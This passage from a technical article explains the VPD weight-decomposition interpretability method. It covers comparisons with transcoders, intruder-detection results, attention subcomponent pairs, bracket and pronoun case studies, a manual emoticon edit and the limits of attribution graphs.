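The last column converts each loss into a share of the original model's training, based on the step at which the original model had the same loss. The model trained for 100,000 steps, so a loss of 2.84 corresponds to about step 27,000, or 27% of training, and a loss of 2.94 to about step 12,000, or 12%. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later on, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in this measure. The differences look smaller as probabilities. At a loss of 2.71, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 6.7%, compared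 with about 5.3% at a loss of 2.94.

The row after random masks measures the accuracy of the short description, which uses only 205 subcomponents per token and recovers 11.8%. The random-mask row doesn't measure this, because random masks leave an unimportant subcomponent switched on at half strength on average, so thousands of subcomponents that the description omits still contribute. Rounding at 0.1 or 0.5 removes some subcomponents rated partly important, so we should expect some damage there. But the other three masked rows use only permitted masks, so the rise from 2.72 to 2.99 among them reflects error in the decomposition.

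Few researchers report this measure, but Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4. When they replaced one layer's activations with the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their own range of 8% to 27% favourable by comparison, since they replaced a whole model. Without the random masks, their range is 8% to 12%, close to the autoencoder's figure.

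It is hard to say how much this comparison means. The researchers note that it assumes both models used their training compute about equally well. The models also differ greatly in size, and we don't know how VPD's error would change in a model as large as GPT-4.

### A comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training transcoders on the same language model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. The test left out attention layers because transcoders are difficult to apply to them.

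There is no obvious way to compare the number of parts across methods. One cross-layer latent can serve several MLPs, while VPD uses two matrices for each MLP, and a VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840 parameters, compared with 1,536 for a latent in a per-layer transcoder. The comparison therefore uses three counts: active parts per transcoder or matrix, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and total parameters in the active parts. With each method's standard training, VPD had a smaller rise in loss at a given level of sparsity on all three counts.

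However, transcoders normally learn to match each MLP's output, while VPD learns to match the model's final output, which is closer to what this test measures. The researchers therefore also trained transcoders on the final output. This raises the question of what a transcoder in a later layer should receive as input. It can receive the activations of the original model, or activations that include the errors of the transcoders before it. A third option is to replace only one MLP at a time. The researchers trained per-layer transcoders in each of these ways and tested them in all three:

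| Method | Rise in loss when tested as trained | Rise in loss when tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors included |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors included | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 on original activations |
| Transcoders trained one MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four inserted |
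| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when the transcoders are tested the way they were trained. For example, transcoders with 16 active latents each, trained on original activations, raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

But the transcoders do far worse when the test changes, probably because they learn to compensate for one another. Suppose the first transcoder's output is always slightly too small. If later transcoders receive this output during training, they can learn to correct for it. When they receive the original activations instead, the same correction introduces an error. A transcoder like this is useful as part of a replacement model, but it doesn't describe what the original MLP does.

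VPD's stability has two likely causes. Its subcomponents add up to the original matrices and pass through the original nonlinearities, which leaves them less room to learn a compensating computation. VPD is also trained with random masking, which resembles all three tests. Transcoders trained on a similar mixture might become more stable too, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the advantage comes from decomposing weights.

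The transcoders also trained on only 500 million tokens, while VPD trained on 26 times as many. More training might have improved the transcoders. The difference also makes them appear to need much less compute than VPD, contrary to Braun and colleagues' suspicion about how much compute dictionaries need. However, these transcoders covered only the MLPs.

VPD's rise of 0.32 to 0.42 is larger than the 0.23 we get from the previous table when only the important subcomponents remain, even though that test also masked the attention matrices. The two evaluations must have differed in some other way, so we shouldn't combine their figures.

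### What a larger model would need

Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious about VPD than they were about SPD. When they tried to apply SPD to language models, they found several faults that had not appeared in toy networks, including SPD's weakness against damaging masks. They call VPD an important step beyond earlier methods and say that it can now decompose models that aren't toys. But they describe 67 million parameters as small, expect to find further faults in larger models, and say that key parts of the method may need rethinking.

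They suggest making the method more efficient and improving the adversarial search and the importance predictor. They suspect a more specialised design than an ordinary transformer would predict the importances more accurately. A bigger model will probably also need a bigger predictor. Deeper models may need more steps of adversarial search, and every step adds another pass through the whole model. Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder avoids this extra computation because it needs only the activations of one layer, with no backward passes through the rest of the network. This helps explain why dictionaries were trained on GPT-4 years before anyone decomposed the weights of a small language model.

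Tuning takes additional computation because each new model usually needs its own settings. The researchers list six that generally need adjusting. They have also found that training works best when the number of available subcomponents is within about a factor of two of the number the model uses, though their main decomposition still worked with about four times as many as it used. Nobody knows beforehand how many a model will use, so they recommend an exploratory run to find out. If a run takes several times as much computation as training the model did, even a few exploratory runs would be very expensive for a large model.

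Decomposing a model only for the data relevant to a particular investigation takes less compute. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest this for narrowly targeted questions and edits, and the July 2026 variant mentioned earlier does this. The GPT-2 experiment is an extreme case, and its problem with invented computation suggests a limit to how much compute this approach can save. When a decomposition has fewer examples to explain, it can more easily explain them with computation the model doesn't do.

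## What the parts do in a language model

VPD's losses contain no terms for verbs, brackets or any other human concept, so training doesn't guarantee that the inputs that need a given part share anything a person would recognise. If they didn't, the network would still have features under the mechanism-first definition, but nobody could describe them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore examined what the subcomponents of their language model respond to, how some of them work together, and whether changing one by hand has the expected effect.

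### Finding the odd one out

Their most systematic check is called intruder detection. For each subcomponent, a second language model acts as the judge. It receives several text examples on which the first model needs that subcomponent, plus one intruder on which it doesn't, and must pick out the intruder. This is easier when the genuine examples have more in common. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, as with one intruder in a group of five. The researchers chose intruders with a similar density of activations, presumably to stop the judge from identifying them by how much of each text was active. They ran the same test on transcoder latents, using the latents' activations instead of causal importances.

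The judge does much better with VPD's examples when only tokens with an importance above 0.1 count. At that cut-off, the subcomponents do about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's output, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output. The cut-off seems fair, because these transcoders already discard faint activations by keeping only the strongest in each batch. But the subcomponents only roughly match ordinary transcoders, so the case for VPD has to rest on something other than how recognisable its parts are.

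A high score also shows only that a part's examples resemble one another, not what they have in common or what the network does with it. And the test is poorly suited to parts that the network needs on almost every token, because hardly any texts can serve as intruders.

The researchers had Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most frequently important subcomponents. It based each label on up to 30 examples and on statistics about the tokens that occurred there and the tokens the decomposed model predicted next. These labels are a useful index, but they sometimes fail to capture what a part does, as with the two parts that respond to position in the text.

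### Some examples

In the second attention layer, VPD found 15 live subcomponents in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix and 97 in the output matrix. Several have an obvious trigger:

| Subcomponent | Active on |
|---|---|
| Key 290 | Newlines and the marker that ends a text |
| Value 42 | "and", "or", "but" and "&" |
| Value 178 | Words about time and, less often, place, such as "December", "2002" and "far" |
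| Output 983 | Titles and introductions, particularly of scientific papers |

Other subcomponents are harder to describe with a single property. According to its label, value subcomponent 346 has a positive activation on function words such as "the" and a negative one on content words, so one part covers two opposite properties. A subcomponent in the first MLP is active on women's names and sentences about women, but also in various other contexts, perhaps scientific ones in particular. Taken literally, the definition gives this part a feature like "about women OR scientific". The small network may really reuse the same weights for both, or VPD may have failed to separate two mechanisms. One output subcomponent is labeled as having no clear pattern.

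The researchers picked out the clean examples, so the examples show that such parts exist but not how common they are. The intruder scores are better evidence on that question.

### Attention as pairs of parts

For each token, an attention head scores that token and every token before it, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. The query matrix W_Q acts on the activations x at the current token, the key matrix W_K acts on the activations y at the earlier token, and the score is the inner product of the two results. Before taking the inner product, the model rotates the two vectors relative to each other by a matrix R, which depends on the distance between the tokens.

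VPD splits both matrices into subcomponents, so it also splits their product. If query subcomponent i reads v_i and writes u_i, and key subcomponent j reads v_j and writes u_j, then

W_QᵀRW_K = the sum over all pairs (i, j) of v_i (u_iᵀRu_j) v_jᵀ

and the score is

the sum over all pairs (i, j) of (x · v_i) × (u_iᵀRu_j) × (v_j · y)

Each pair therefore adds the product of three numbers to the score. The first depends on the current token, the second only on the weights and the distance between the tokens, and the third on the earlier token. If the numbers are 2, 0.5 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the earlier token's score, which multiplies that token's attention by e³, or about 20, relative to the other tokens.

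The 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents form 720 pairs. To recover the score exactly, we would also have to include the unused subcomponents and the Δ-components.

The layer has six heads, and each uses its own 128 of the 768 numbers in u, so the middle number can differ between heads. None of the query or key subcomponents has all its weight in a single head, and most have some weight in every head. Researchers have usually treated the head as the unit of analysis, but here the unit is a pair of subcomponents that can act in several heads at once.

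The middle number is useful because we can calculate it without running the model on any text. Bushnaq and colleagues first scale it by the lengths of the read directions. They then choose its sign by checking whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative on the tokens where it is needed. Plotting the result against distance shows which pairs favour nearby tokens, which favour distant ones and which do neither. The two overlapping "it is" detectors discussed earlier came from this analysis.

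### Attending to the previous token

Many language models have an attention head that mostly attends to the token just before the current one. In this model, one head in the second layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and other heads in that layer also give that token a substantial share.

The two parts mentioned earlier that are needed on almost every token are query subcomponent 316 (96.7% of tokens) and key subcomponent 329 (99.8%). They also have the largest weights in their matrices. Their middle number is highest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones in several heads, not just the one that attends most to the previous token.

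The researchers tested this with two ablations. In the first, they removed query subcomponents and measured the average attention at each distance. Removing query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid them much attention, while removing other query subcomponents had no visible effect. Because 316 also interacts with other keys, they then removed only the pair's contribution to the scores on individual texts. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had paid them strong or moderate attention. These results are convincing evidence that a single mechanism spans several heads.

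Query subcomponent 316 also interacts with key subcomponent 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets, newlines and common words such as "the" and "and". The interaction is strongest at longer distances, and different heads cover different ranges. The pair appears to direct attention to the last few boundaries in the text, which would help the model work out whether it is inside a quotation or a list. The evidence for this behaviour is weaker because it comes from the weights and from inspecting attention on sample texts, without the kind of ablation used for the previous-token pair.

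Key 119 has a sensible feature under the mechanism-first definition, roughly "this token marks a boundary". Parts 316 and 329 don't, and the researchers worked out what they do from the weights and ablations. The pair's behaviour depends on the distance between two tokens, which isn't a property of either token. A researcher who only collected the inputs for each part and looked for a theme would miss one of the layer's main behaviours.

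### Closing a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues studied single predictions to follow a computation through the whole model. For example, after the text "<u, v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The model needs hundreds of subcomponents even for this short prompt, but many of them contribute to predictions at other tokens or of other possible next words. They therefore kept the subcomponents fixed and optimised a new set of importances for this prompt alone, requiring only that ">" remain likely after "v".

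When the researchers used the importances directly as masks, multiplying each subcomponent by its importance, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict ">" correctly. But these 14 fail completely under adversarial masks. When they required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks, 158 subcomponents remained.

The 14 parts describe a real route, in which information about "<" passes through the third attention layer to the position of "v", and from there to subcomponents in the third and fourth MLPs that raise the probability of ">". The last two of these MLP subcomponents are the pair tested earlier for redundancy. Removing both lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046, and much of the lost probability goes to other closing symbols, such as ")". So these two parts seem to determine which kind of closing bracket comes next, while other parts signal that something needs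 closing.

The 158-part version shows a more complicated process, in which the second and third attention layers work partly in series. In the second layer, the token "v" attends to "<" partly through the previous-token pair and partly through key 119, the boundary detector. The information this brings to "v" helps activate a query in the third layer that is specific to closing symbols, and this query matches keys that respond to opening symbols. Removing the second layer's contribution at "v" from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015.

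Removing the second attention layer's output parts from the 158-part version left the probability of ">" at about 1.000 when the importances were used as masks. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to what happened in the original model. A researcher using only the importances as masks would have concluded that this layer didn't matter.

A second case study shows the size of the gap. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The probabilities with the two reduced versions were:

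| Parts kept | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and favours an object pronoun. With only these parts, the model gives its prediction a higher probability than the original does, because the parts that support other continuations are missing. This is a warning sign, since an accurate account of the model should also reproduce its uncertainty. The 150-part version isn't complete either, since its probability fell below the original 0.586 under the adversarial masks, even though the search took only four steps.

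The adversarial test could in principle be too harsh here, because its search might exploit noise. With only one prompt, the researchers couldn't prevent this by sharing masks across texts. Instead, they let the search adjust only the subcomponents that were already important somewhere in the prompt, and gave the rest random masks. The search may still exploit some noise among those hundreds of subcomponents, but that can't easily explain why the six-part version did so much worse than the 150-part version under the same search.

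The small versions can still suggest hypotheses. For "The prince lost", six parts were again enough to predict "his". When the researchers ran the princess prompt with the six parts from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". The four parts that carry gender in the prince version respond in male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts male pronouns unless something indicates otherwise.

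### Changing an emoticon by hand

If a subcomponent reads one thing and writes another, we should be able to change the model's behaviour by replacing what it writes. The researchers tried this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six subcomponents in the third MLP's output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They edited one of them, number 2359, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

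The edit leaves the subcomponent's read direction v alone and replaces its write direction u:

W′ = W − (u + α × d)vᵀ

The vector d is the unit-length direction that the model's final step turns into the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting uvᵀ removes the old part, and subtracting α × dvᵀ puts a new one in its place. The edit subtracts the new part because this subcomponent's inner product with the activations is negative on emoticons. If it is −2 and α is 3, the new part adds 6 times d, which makes "o" more likely. On tokens where the inner product is close to zero, the edit changes almost nothing.

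For comparison, the researchers trained adapters with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that learns a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. They trained one set on 10 examples and another on 947. Each example consisted of a token that needed subcomponent 2359 and the 20 tokens on either side. The adapters learned to predict "o" after that token while leaving the other predictions unchanged.

The researchers then measured unwanted changes in the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and in the rest of the dataset. The adapters trained on 10 examples caused less unwanted change than the manual edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. The adapters trained on 947 examples caused less than the manual edit in both places.

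Goodfire's summary presents the edit as evidence that VPD finds real mechanisms in the model, though it acknowledges the performance gap. The full paper is more cautious. It describes the example as cherry-picked, because Goodfire chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. It also describes the investigation as very preliminary, since Goodfire used the first interpretable editing technique it tried. A better choice of direction might avoid disturbing the fourth layer, which lies between the edited matrix and the output.

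The experiment also tests only half of the part, because the edit keeps the read direction and discards the write direction. The edit's success shows that the read direction detects emoticons well, but not that VPD correctly identified what the original part wrote. A probe trained to detect emoticons might have supplied a direction that worked just as well.

The comparison also depends on the decomposition for both training and evaluation. Subcomponent 2359 picked out the adapters' training examples, and the success measure was the average probability of "o" on tokens where that same subcomponent was active, so emoticons handled only by the other five subcomponents wouldn't have counted. However, this also shows a practical use for the method, since it can find unlabelled examples of a behaviour.

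### What an attribution graph leaves out

The researchers traced the pathways for brackets and pronouns with attribution graphs. Each node is a subcomponent at a particular token, and each connection has a number:

attribution from A to B = (rate at which B's activation changes with A's) × (A's activation) × (A's causal importance)

To measure only direct effects, they block the gradient from passing through any other subcomponent between A and B. The graph then shows which parts influence which others on that prompt, and how strongly.

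The attribution graph doesn't show how the influences combine. Suppose two parts contribute a = 0.8 and b = 0.8 to a neuron, and both have an importance of 1. One neuron might output a + b, and another ReLU(a + b − 1). For small changes, both outputs rise at the same rate as a and b, so all the attributions are 0.8. But if we remove the first part, the first neuron's output falls from 1.6 to 0.8, while the second's falls from 0.6 to 0. The second neuron needs both parts to activate, but the graph is the same for both neurons.

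For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish an attribution graph from a computational graph, which would specify how to calculate each part's activation from the activations of earlier parts. We can't calculate the model's output from an attribution graph without going back to the model. So the bracket and pronoun studies describe where information flows but don't explain the computation. The attributions also come from gradients, so they can badly underestimate the effect of removing a part, as in the earlier example with a probability of 0.99995.

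Connections into the query, key and value matrices and each MLP's first matrix should be easy to turn into a real computation, because these matrices' inputs are sums of what earlier parts wrote, apart from a rescaling step. Connections into the attention output matrices and each MLP's second matrix are harder, because they pass through attention or a layer of 3,072 neurons. In principle, each neuron's output could depend on every part that writes to the MLP.

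The interactions may be simpler than that. If two circuits in the same MLP do unrelated jobs, interference between them would cause errors, so training should discourage it. The researchers tested this with a rough score for each pair of parts, based on how much the two parts write to the same neurons and how often both are needed on the same tokens. In the first MLP, most pairs scored far lower than a part paired with itself. Many of the high scores came from parts in the same group or from a few parts that interact with almost all the others.

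The second MLP had many more interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a further sign that VPD's decomposition of the second layer is "somewhat pathological". The previous-token pair, the boundary detector and the "it is" detectors all come from that layer's attention matrices, so a better decomposition might divide those behaviours differently.
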